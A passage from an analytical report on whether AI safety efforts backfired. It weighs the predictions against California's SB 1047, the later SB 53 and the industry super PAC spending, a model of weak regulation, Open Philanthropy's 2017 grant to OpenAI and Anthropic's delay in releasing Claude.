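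The September warnings quickly affected what politicians said. Within about 48 hours of Coxon's resignation, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". But Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced their bill to pause advanced AI the week before Coxon resigned, so his post cannot have prompted it, though earlier warnings may have. The claim that warnings made politicians more willing to regulate AI is "supported". The claims that this willingness has made AI safer and that the same warnings fed a race are both "plausible but untested".

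## Predictions of backfire in the fight over California's AI safety bill

In 2024, two years before the warnings of September 2026, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most powerful AI models. Opponents predicted that it would do more harm than good, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill's effects as a law therefore can't be observed, but California and other states have since passed weaker laws that test some of the same predictions. A separate charge is that the bill backfired even without becoming law, by provoking the AI industry to spend heavily against politicians who want to regulate it.

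### What the bill required

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train, according to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). It also covered models built from these with more than $10 million of large-scale further training. Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

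The blogger thezvi writes in *Guide to SB 1047* that the fine for a first violation that led to harm is 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. If that computing cost $100 million, the fine would be $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for a later one.

Three advocacy groups, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, co-sponsored the bill, according to an analysis for the California State Senate. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) reports that the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported it, while Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and former chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, opposed it. Musk also supported it. After the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, amended it in August, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Both houses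 passed it by wide margins, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

### Five predictions and who made them

In a letter to Wiener published in August 2024, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to "leave the state in search of greater opportunity elsewhere" (OpenAI, 2024). He quoted a similar warning from Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress. *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, published by the R Street Institute, predicted "severe unintended consequences" for innovation and the economy. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) argued that the bill covered only the largest models and could give the public "a false sense of security".

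| Prediction | Who made it | Their interest |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers and founders will leave California | OpenAI | The bill would have regulated it |
| Companies will incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from California | Lofgren | She represents part of Silicon Valley |
| Free, open AI models will end | Yann LeCun, then at Meta | Meta gave away its Llama models |
| Innovation and the economy will suffer | The coalition | Its signatories were campaigning against the bill |
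| The public will feel safer than it is | Newsom | His state had 32 of the 50 leading AI companies |

Some of these predictions fit the bill's text badly. The coalition complained that developers would have to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models, but it was writing about an earlier version, and the final one required "reasonable care". A company could not have escaped the bill by moving its head office to Texas, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in California. Lofgren's other suggestion, that companies might refuse to release models in California, makes more sense. The duty to shut a model down covered only copies that the developer controlled, so Meta would not have had to switch off copies of its open models on other people's computers. It might still have worried about liability for what other people did with them. The law professor Lawrence Lessig made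 the opposite prediction, that the bill would make open models safer and therefore more popular.

### Hirschman's perversity thesis

People used arguments like these against reforms long before anyone proposed to regulate AI. The economist Albert Hirschman sorted them into three types in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991). The perversity thesis is that a reform will produce the opposite of its aim, as when critics say welfare makes people poorer. The futility thesis is that it will change nothing, and the jeopardy thesis is that its drawbacks will be too great or that it will endanger something valuable. Hirschman found all three in attacks on the French Revolution, universal suffrage and the welfare state.

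Most of the predictions about SB 1047 were jeopardy arguments. If engineers had moved to Texas, California would have lost jobs and taxes, but AI would not necessarily have become more dangerous. Those losses belong in an estimate of net harm, but they are not a backfire, because the bill's aim was to prevent catastrophes. Only Newsom's "false sense of security" clearly belongs under perversity. It resembles Peltzman's argument about safer cars, and the bill would have backfired in this way only if the loss of care outweighed whatever protection the bill provided. (His point that small models may be equally dangerous is different. If he was right, the bill would have left a gap, which is a failure.)

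Recognising an argument as a standard one doesn't refute it. Hirschman accepted that perverse effects happen, though he thought they were much rarer than opponents of reform suggest. A reflexive prediction that prison visits would turn boys towards crime, or that a heart drug would kill heart patients, would have been right. The useful response to a prediction of backfire is to ask how it would happen and what data support it.

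### What plain packaging did in Australia

Tobacco companies made a prediction of backfire that people could check. Australia began requiring cigarettes to be sold in drab packs without logos in December 2012. The companies had warned that such packs would be easy to counterfeit and would increase the illicit trade, which would undermine the policy by giving smokers cheaper cigarettes.

KPMG, a consultancy working for three tobacco companies, estimated that the illicit share of tobacco consumption rose from about 12% in 2012 to about 14% in 2013. But in Australia's national household drug survey, the share of smokers who said they were using unbranded tobacco fell from about 5% in 2010 to under 4% in 2013. KPMG relied partly on discarded packs, and its clients had a stake in the result. The survey relied on smokers, who may not admit to buying illegally, and its question about unbranded tobacco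 did not cover illicit cigarettes that carry a brand. Even KPMG's figure is a rise of only about two points, so the prediction of a large, rapid increase is "contradicted", while a small increase remains possible.

Illicit sales did become very large in the 2020s, but by then the government had raised tobacco tax by 12.5% eight times between 2013 and 2020, multiplying it by about 2.6 (1.125⁸). Saving that much money is a far stronger reason to buy illegally than disliking the packet. Someone who compared only 2012 with 2025 could easily blame the packs for growth in illicit sales that the tax caused.

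### Evidence from people with a stake

As the tobacco case suggests, a company's unsupported prediction about a law that would regulate it deserves very little weight, because the company would probably make the prediction whether or not it was true. Suppose there was a 95% chance that OpenAI would forecast an exodus if one was coming, and a 90% chance if one wasn't. By Bayes' rule, the forecast multiplies the odds of an exodus by 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06.

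Evidence that other people can inspect can be good even when its source has a stake in the outcome. If OpenAI had produced a lease on a building in Texas that took effect only if Newsom signed the bill, the lease would have been good evidence, though an investigator would still want to know what the company had left out.

Two opinion polls about the bill show how much the wording of a question can affect the result. The bill had 28% support in a poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, and about 70% in a poll by a think tank that favours regulation. The Chamber's question mentioned fines of tens of millions of dollars for "small startup companies", although the bill covered only models that cost far more than most start-ups could spend. The think tank's question described safety tests and liability but no drawbacks. Both organisations had an interest in the result, and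 each question's wording favoured its sponsor's position.

Actions that burden a company are better evidence than forecasts. OpenAI (2025) wrote to California in August that it intended to sign the European Union's code of practice for AI, which it said "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California". A company that agrees to such rules in Europe is less likely to leave its home state over them. The letter was also lobbying, since it asked California not to duplicate those requirements.

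Supporters can be self-interested too. Musk's endorsement of SB 1047 seems to go against his interest because the bill would have applied to his AI company, but it would also have applied to OpenAI, which he was suing. The advocacy groups behind the bill had reputations and donors to consider, so their forecasts also deserve less weight.

### After the weaker laws

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. A California State Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as narrower than the vetoed bill and based on transparency. An Assembly analysis of a later version of the bill lists further concessions, such as lighter duties for developers that make less than $500 million.

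| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk |
| Can the law forbid a release? | Yes, if the risk is unreasonable | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes, from 2026 | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Required, but some kinds only if harm resulted |

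New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it to bring it closer to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027, so it can't have driven anyone out of New York yet. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, counts the New York and California laws and an Illinois law, SB 315, as the strongest state laws on advanced AI. In September 2026 Newsom signed two more bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a framework for independent audits. They bring California closer to SB 1047, but they are only weeks old.

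SB 53 is therefore the only one that has been in force long enough to test. Because it lacks the parts of SB 1047 that opponents feared most, its effects can be used to test only the broader prediction that any state law on advanced AI would make companies withhold their models or leave.

For SB 53, the first half of that prediction, that leading developers would withhold their models from California, is "contradicted". OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, eight months after the law took effect, and customers in California would have noticed at once if the law had deterred leading developers from releasing models there. Departures are harder to judge. None of the main accounts of the law reports that a leading developer moved away because of it, but companies can take years to relocate, and they may quietly open their next office elsewhere. Newsom's figure of 32 companies out of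 50 could serve as a baseline if somebody repeats the count in 2028.

SB 53 provides almost no evidence about LeCun's prediction, because it does not make a developer responsible for taking care over what others do with an open model. No one has measured whether the law made people complacent, but there is some evidence that it didn't. California's politicians went on to pass the audit laws, and in November 2026 two-thirds of American voters said in an exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, as NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports. The poll was national, though, and after a year of AI-enabled hacking people might have been worried whatever California did.

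All five predictions about SB 1047 itself remain "plausible but untested". The bill was vetoed, so it never produced the kind of evidence that went against the tobacco companies.

### Did the bill organise its own opponents?

A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not give money to candidates. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs that wants light national rules for AI. It started in August 2025 and raised $125 million by the end of the year, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Its largest donors include Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Its supporters also favour federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws.

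If SB 1047 provoked all this, the donors should be people who opposed the bill. The claim passes this hoop test, since both OpenAI and the firm Andreessen Horowitz had fought the bill. But people who oppose one AI law will probably oppose the next. Kwon's letter is better evidence for a smaller link. He wrote it in response to SB 1047 and argued mainly that the federal government, rather than the states, should regulate advanced AI. But he was already pointing to federal bills that OpenAI supported.

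The dates fit other causes better.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Colorado passes a law on discrimination by AI |
| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| November 2024 | Trump wins the presidency |
| March 2025 | New York legislators introduce the RAISE Act |
| July 2025 | The US Senate votes 99 to 1 against a freeze on state AI laws |
| August 2025 | Leading the Future starts |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
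| December 2025 | Trump orders federal agencies to challenge state AI laws |

The donors had won the fight over SB 1047 eleven months before the super PAC Leading the Future began. By August 2025 they had more recent reasons to act, including two new state bills and a defeat in the Senate. They also had a model in Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. HR NEWS reports that Fairshake had spent tens of millions of dollars in the 2024 elections, and one of Leading the Future's two leaders had been its spokesman. Trump had revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety in his first month back in office, so he might well have opposed state rules even if Wiener had never written a bill.

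The group's public statements are about state laws in general. Its strategist Zac Moffatt said it backs candidates who understand "the need for a national regulatory framework on AI", according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026) describes its candidates as opponents of a "patchwork" of state regulations. A critic quoted in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* says the group wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers out of regulating AI at all. None of these statements mentions SB 1047. A pitch to donors that named the bill would be smoking-gun evidence, but none has become public.

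The choice of target also suggests that the donors were not mainly reacting to California's bill. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) calls Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, the first major target of the pro-AI groups. Wiener ran for Congress in the same year. If the donors had mainly been angry about SB 1047, he would have been the obvious person to punish, though they may have thought him too hard to beat in San Francisco.

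The claim that state AI bills as a group helped provoke the super PAC is "supported". The claim that SB 1047 in particular helped provoke it is "plausible but untested", because the later bills and the example of Fairshake might have been enough without SB 1047.

### What the money bought

Public First, a rival network that wants stricter rules, also spent heavily in the November 2026 elections. Scripps News reports that Anthropic gave half of the $80 million raised by one of the network's arms.

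| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

The success rates, 85% and 59%, do not show which group's money worked better. NDTV Profit notes that Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, who would have won anyway. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that linked committees spent $4.8 million on a Republican senator who lost in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* adds that two other Republicans lost after the network had spent more than $500,000 on them.

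Bores lost his primary in June after Leading the Future had spent $8 million against him and Public First had spent $15 million on his behalf. The attack may have caused his defeat, but the spending totals can't show that, so the result doesn't prove the industry's power. His defeat also cost the winning side money. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, and another large donor said he would not give again.

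SB 1047 backfired politically only if AI is less regulated today than it would have been if Wiener had never introduced the bill. The record gives little support to that. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws, Congress has not overridden them, and voters elected Wiener to the House of Representatives. The claim that SB 1047 helped to produce SB 53 is "supported", because the steps between the two bills are documented. Newsom promised in his veto message to work with experts on a better approach, a working group reported in June 2025, and SB 53 carries out the group's recommendations, according to the Assembly's analysis.

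A policy adviser at one of the bill's sponsors went further, saying through Senator Scott Wiener's office that the bill had "inspired a national movement". He said this immediately after the veto, when there was not yet much of a movement to measure. If he was right, the bill also deserves some blame for the super PAC that formed to resist that movement, because supporters who credit the bill with the later state laws must also count the reaction to those laws. The claim that the bill did net political harm is "plausible but untested".

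### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

SB 1047's critics did little to explain how a safety law could reduce safety. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) offer a theoretical explanation in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. In their model, one company builds a general AI system and a second adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Each can make the product safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the companies share the revenue.

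Let s₀ be the level of safety when the first company hands the system over, and s₁ the final level. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If revenue equals s₁ and they split it evenly, then

first company's profit = ½s₁ − s₀²

second company's profit = ½s₁ − (s₁ − s₀)²

Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 units of safety, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The final safety level is 0.50, and each company earns 0.1875.

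Now a regulator requires the second company to deliver a safety level of at least 0.49, just below the product's current 0.50. The first company can then spend nothing on safety and leave the second to reach 0.49 alone. The second company receives 0.245 and spends 0.49² = 0.240, so it still makes a small profit and stays in business. The first company's profit rises to 0.245. The rule lowers the final safety level from 0.50 to 0.49.

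The same equations give the results for other rules.

| Rule | First company adds | Second company adds | Final safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Second company must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Second company must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Second company must reach 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| First must reach 0.50, second must reach 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

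The minimum backfires here when it is between 0.375 and 0.50. If it is lower, the first company earns more by doing its share, and if it is higher, the rule forces safety up. With suitable minimums for both companies, safety doubles and each earns 0.25, because each can rely on the other to do its share. In the published version, the companies renegotiate their revenue split once they know the rule, and a minimum of 0.49 still results in a final level of 0.49.

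Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule of this kind backfires however the two companies share the revenue, as long as neither takes all of it. The proof shows that a minimum standard can reduce safety even if everybody obeys it. It doesn't show how often real rules fall into the harmful range, or that any has. The result depends on assumptions such as customers paying for safety, costs that rise with the square of effort, and a first company that loses nothing by leaving the work to somebody else. A developer that fears lawsuits or a damaged reputation might keep up its efforts.

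The model also supports SB 1047's opponents less than the paper's title suggests. In the model, the backfire comes from regulating only the company that adapts the system, whereas SB 1047 would mainly have regulated the companies that build the largest AI models. Newsom objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings. A law that followed his objection by weakly regulating only those uses would be closer to the case in which Laufer and colleagues find backfire. Researchers could look for this effect in practice by checking whether AI developers cut their own safety testing after a regulator sets a minimum standard for the firms that adapt their models.

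## How safety funders and Anthropic judge their own record

The companies that predicted harm from SB 1047 had an interest in convincing people, whereas people who made a safety decision themselves would rather believe that it did no harm. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and a group of OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic in 2021. Critics say both decisions sped up the AI race they were meant to make safer. Several people were involved in both decisions, and some of them have publicly defended their choices.

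### Thirty million dollars and a seat on the board

The funder Open Philanthropy agreed to pay OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director were to oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research. Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

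The published reasoning does not discuss whether the money might speed up AI. Advancing the state of the art, which critics now count as the harm, was one of the funder's criteria for choosing a partner and so counted in OpenAI's favour.

Open Philanthropy considered OpenAI and DeepMind the best candidates, largely on the advice of its technical advisers. Two of those advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were researchers at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The funder disclosed these ties on the same page, so readers can treat its judgement with caution, but the disclosure doesn't make that judgement independent.

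The ties later became closer. According to Landau-Taylor, Karnofsky gave up his board seat because of the conflict of interest when the Amodeis left to start Anthropic, and Helen Toner replaced him. Karnofsky's wife is now Anthropic's president, which 80,000 Hours disclosed when it interviewed him. It also disclosed that Open Philanthropy was 80,000 Hours' largest supporter. Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. His assessment of either decision is therefore also an assessment of friends, family or an employer.

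### Did the grant speed OpenAI up?

On the Effective Altruism Forum, Moskovitz wrote that he saw an "effectively 0%" chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant. He is right. OpenAI launched in December 2015, fifteen months before the funder announced the grant, which contradicts the claim that the grant created it. A more serious charge, and a harder one to answer, is that the money let OpenAI do more research sooner.

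Moskovitz doubts this too. After rereading some messages from the time and talking to Karnofsky, he concluded that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money earlier, and so would have raised funds and set up its for-profit company before 2019. Or its other donors might have given more. He hopes the grant slowed AI down.

Another participant compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a model impressive enough to attract a huge investment. The chance of at least one success in n draws is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, so how much an extra $30 million raises that chance depends on how much OpenAI could have spent without it.

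| Money available without the grant | Chance of success without it | Chance with $30 million more | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 26% | 26 points |
| $100 million | 63.4% | 72.9% | 9.5 points |
| $1 billion | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 0.001 points |

OpenAI's original backers had pledged up to $1 billion, and the grant was almost irrelevant if they would have paid all of it. But OpenAI seems to have spent only about $30 million in 2017, and if the backers would have paid only a small part of the pledge, $10 million a year mattered. Moskovitz objected to the analogy because, as a board member of another AI laboratory, he had seen investors respond to smaller milestones and a good story. OpenAI's accounts and budget requests from 2017 to 2019 would be better evidence than either man's view of how research gets funded.

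The main thing OpenAI received may have been an endorsement rather than money. Soon after the grant was announced, Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that if the sum meant little to OpenAI, it must have wanted something else, most obviously endorsement as a safety project. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. His objection holds even if other donors would have replaced every dollar, because they couldn't have replaced the endorsement of a funder known for worrying about AI. Testing it would require asking the researchers who joined OpenAI after March 2017 whether the endorsement had influenced them.

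The claims that the grant sped up AI and that it bought useful influence are both "plausible but untested". Karnofsky said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023 that the grant was made partly to take part in OpenAI's early decisions and that this had benefits, but he named no decision that he had changed. Moskovitz wrote that Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance. He added that it is hard to establish what difference one director makes, and that legal reasons might limit what can be made public. An assessment that counts the board seat as a benefit also has to count what Toner did with it, including her vote to dismiss Altman.

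### A laboratory that did not want to start a race

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why people worried about AI would build it. Safety researchers need large, capable models to study, because some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability and some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic acknowledges that building these models could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. It generally kept its capabilities research unpublished because it did "not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress".

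Anthropic also held back the first version of Claude, which it trained in the spring of 2022 and used for safety research instead of releasing. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME, describes Amodei deciding that summer to keep testing Claude internally, about three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. NDTV reports that Amodei said in 2026 he had feared Claude "would kick off an arms race". At the Council on Foreign Relations, he also mentioned doubts about the model's safety and put the delay at roughly six months. Claude launched in March 2023, at least nine months after the spring of 2022, so the length of the delay depends on where one starts counting.

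Holding back Claude probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, by Perrigo's account, which makes the company's stated motive easier to believe. If Claude would have set off the same boom as ChatGPT, the decision delayed that boom by about three months. But the public might have ignored a chatbot from a start-up of about 50 people. The race began anyway, and Amodei told Perrigo that he suspected he had been right but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

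By March 2024 Anthropic was selling Claude 3, which Perrigo calls by some measures the most capable AI system then available to the public. Critics say Amodei had privately led early investors to believe that Anthropic would not push the frontier in this way. Some employees reportedly replied that not pushing the frontier was a strategy at the time and never a commitment. The 2023 statement doesn't settle the dispute, because it committed Anthropic only to being "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities", which doesn't rule out releasing the most capable model.

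Anthropic made one firm promise in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Futurism, it pledged to stop training a model, and not to deploy it, if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank, warned in Perrigo's article that such commitments "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive". Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone". In the new policy, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic argues that if one company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

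Strait was right that the promise might not last. He may also have been right about the reason, since Amodei said that same month that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" (Fortune, 2026). But a company that sincerely believed pausing alone was useless would also have dropped the promise.

### Three to five months, from a comment thread

The most specific estimate of the harm comes from a commenter in a 2023 online discussion. He guessed that over about nine months Anthropic's existence had caused rivals to add two significant features to their products and had brought powerful AI three to five months closer. He based the estimate of three to five months mainly on his belief that OpenAI would have released ChatGPT and GPT-4 later without Anthropic.

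He offered no documents for that belief. Claude was not on sale when ChatGPT came out, so the belief can be true only if OpenAI already knew about Claude and feared it. That is quite possible, since Anthropic's founders used to work at OpenAI, but a message from November 2022 showing this would be much stronger evidence than speculation.

The person he was arguing with pointed out a second gap, which is that releasing a product four months early does not bring transformative AI four months closer, because the underlying model already existed and researchers would have kept working on the next one. If a tenth of the four months carried through, the effect would be about 12 days. The commenter thought the effect would be more than four months, since early products attract money and talent that speed up later work. Neither had evidence about the fraction that carries through. The claim that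 Anthropic intensified the race is "plausible but untested", as is the larger claim that it did net harm. The figure of three to five months adds precision but no support.

### What would refute the defences?

Defenders of the grant and Anthropic rely on three arguments. Each could be true, and each depends on a claim about the past that records could contradict.

| Defence | How its defenders use it | Evidence that would refute it |
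|---|---|---|
| It would have happened anyway | Other donors would have paid; rivals would have raced without Anthropic | OpenAI budgets showing experiments that only the grant made possible; messages showing that a rival moved a release forward because of Claude |
| We gained influence | Karnofsky sat on the board; rivals published safety policies after Anthropic did | Minutes in which his advice changed no decision; drafts showing that rivals had planned their policies already |
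| A worse actor would have led | The company in OpenAI's place would have cared less; a lone pause hands the lead to the careless | Evidence that the likely replacement was at least as careful, or that rivals slow down when one company does |

The claim that an outcome "would have happened anyway" is often partly true, but it is usually wrong about timing. If a replacement donor would have taken a year to appear, the original donation still brought the outcome forward by a year, so the defender has to say how long the replacement would have taken and why.

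Anyone who defends a laboratory on the grounds that a worse actor would take its place needs to name that actor. Karnofsky said on the podcast that OpenAI is probably much more interested in the risks of AI than the company he guesses would exist in its place. In 2017, though, the obvious alternative leader was DeepMind, whose co-founder Shane Legg also feared AGI. DeepMind under Google might have been more reckless than OpenAI, but showing that requires comparing how the two behaved. Anthropic's version of the argument can be tested by looking at what rivals do when one laboratory stops, but OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 was too short to show much.

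### Almost right, but never almost wrong

For *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998), the psychologist Philip Tetlock went back to specialists who had forecast political events, such as whether the Soviet Communist Party would keep power, and questioned them again once the outcome was known. Those who had been confident and wrong mostly kept the beliefs behind their forecasts. Many argued that they had nearly been right, saying for example that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 could have succeeded if the plotters had been more competent.

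This is a close-call counterfactual, a claim that history almost took a different course. Experts also defended failed forecasts by saying that the predicted event was just late, that an unforeseeable shock had intervened, or that their mistake had been the right one to make because underestimating the danger would have been worse. Experts whose forecasts had come true were much less willing to admit that they had almost been wrong.

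A claimed close call can be true despite Tetlock's findings, and the coup may really have come close to succeeding. The bias shows when people say the outcome could easily have been different after they lost, but not after they won. A supporter of the OpenAI board's attempt to remove Altman might say that it would have worked if the directors had published their evidence. That person should also be willing to say that some successful safety effort would have failed if one meeting had gone differently.

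Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic "arguably had the opportunity" to have the success that ChatGPT had. This claim is also a borderline case. It suggests that Anthropic gave up something large, which would make its restraint more important, but Anthropic's staff can't know how the public would have received Claude.

### Credit for the good, fate for the bad

People judging their own record can be inconsistent by taking credit for good effects and calling the bad ones inevitable. Amodei told Perrigo that he wanted Anthropic to set off a "race to the top" by pressing competitors to adopt safety commitments, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar policies. If Anthropic can influence its rivals' policies, its products can presumably influence how fast they release theirs. If the race to release products was inevitable, the safety policies may have been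 too, since governments were asking for them. A defender could argue that rivals copy a document more readily than they slow down, but would need evidence for this. One check would be whether rivals also weaken their policies now that Anthropic has weakened its own.

Critics make the reverse error. Landau-Taylor calls the safety movement's record a series of "own goals", including both the grant and Anthropic. He thinks the movement was powerful enough to accelerate AI more than anybody else, but denies that it has any special ability to steer AI well. The commenter who gave the figure of three to five months said he distrusted arguments that others would have done the same thing, because they assume too much about what would have happened otherwise. He then assumed that OpenAI would have taken its time without Anthropic.

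Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory's work is associated with 6 units of benefit and 10 of harm. What it caused is

effect = size × (1 − chance that it would have happened anyway)

| Who is counting | Chance the benefit was coming anyway | Chance the harm was coming anyway | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | 10% | 90% | 5.4 − 1.0 = +4.4 |
| Critic | 90% | 10% | 0.6 − 9.0 = −8.4 |
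| Somebody who discounts both equally | 50% | 50% | 3.0 − 5.0 = −2.0 |

Discounting an intervention's benefits and harms by the same percentage because "it would have happened anyway" can shrink the net effect but never change its sign. A defender who uses this argument to turn a net harm into a net benefit must be discounting the harm more heavily. This is sometimes justified, because preventing a race with many competitors may be harder than inventing a safety method, but each percentage needs its own evidence.

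### Safeguards that some people have used

A decision-maker can write down predictions before acting. Open Philanthropy partly did this in 2017, when it published three questions for judging its grant to OpenAI, promised informal yearly reviews and planned a deeper review after three years. But the questions included no numbers. One was whether the partnership had produced concrete differences at OpenAI "and/or changes in our thinking", and almost any grant changes the funder's thinking. Karnofsky and Moskovitz did not cite the promised reviews when they defended the grant.

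A better prediction would give a probability, a date and a result that would count as harm, such as a 20% chance that the money lets OpenAI train its next large model at least six months sooner. It would also cover DeepMind, which got no grant. If both laboratories hired alignment researchers at the same rate, the funder would have little reason to credit its board seat for OpenAI's hiring.

Outside reviewers help if they don't depend on the people they review. OpenAI let staff from METR and Redwood Research examine the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic has invited METR to study incidents at Anthropic. Those reviews cover particular accidents, not the larger question of whether Anthropic's existence has made AI safer. To answer that, a reviewer would need to see release plans and board papers, and to have an income that doesn't come from Anthropic or its investors. These requirements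 rule out many of the people who know most about the question.

Published documents let outsiders check an organization's account of its decisions. Open Philanthropy's page is valuable because readers can compare the 2017 reasoning with what people said later, although OpenAI's staff reviewed the text before publication. Most of OpenAI's founding emails became public only because Musk sued. Anthropic could release its records of the 2022 decision on Claude, with private details removed, to show whether anyone wrote down a fear of a race before ChatGPT made that motive look admirable.

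The hardest safeguard to apply to one's own work is to require the same standard of proof for benefit and harm. In one experiment, Tetlock showed specialists imaginary discoveries from the Soviet archives, and they found more fault with the research when the result contradicted their views. Evaluators can check themselves for this bias by imagining the opposite finding and asking whether the same evidence would still seem good enough. Christiano came fairly close to equal treatment when he estimated both the harm and the benefit of his work on RLHF and let Habryka challenge the figures in public. Richard Clarke Cabot went further in the 1930s when he used a coin toss to decide which boys got a counsellor, making it possible to discover later that his faith in counselling might have been misplaced.
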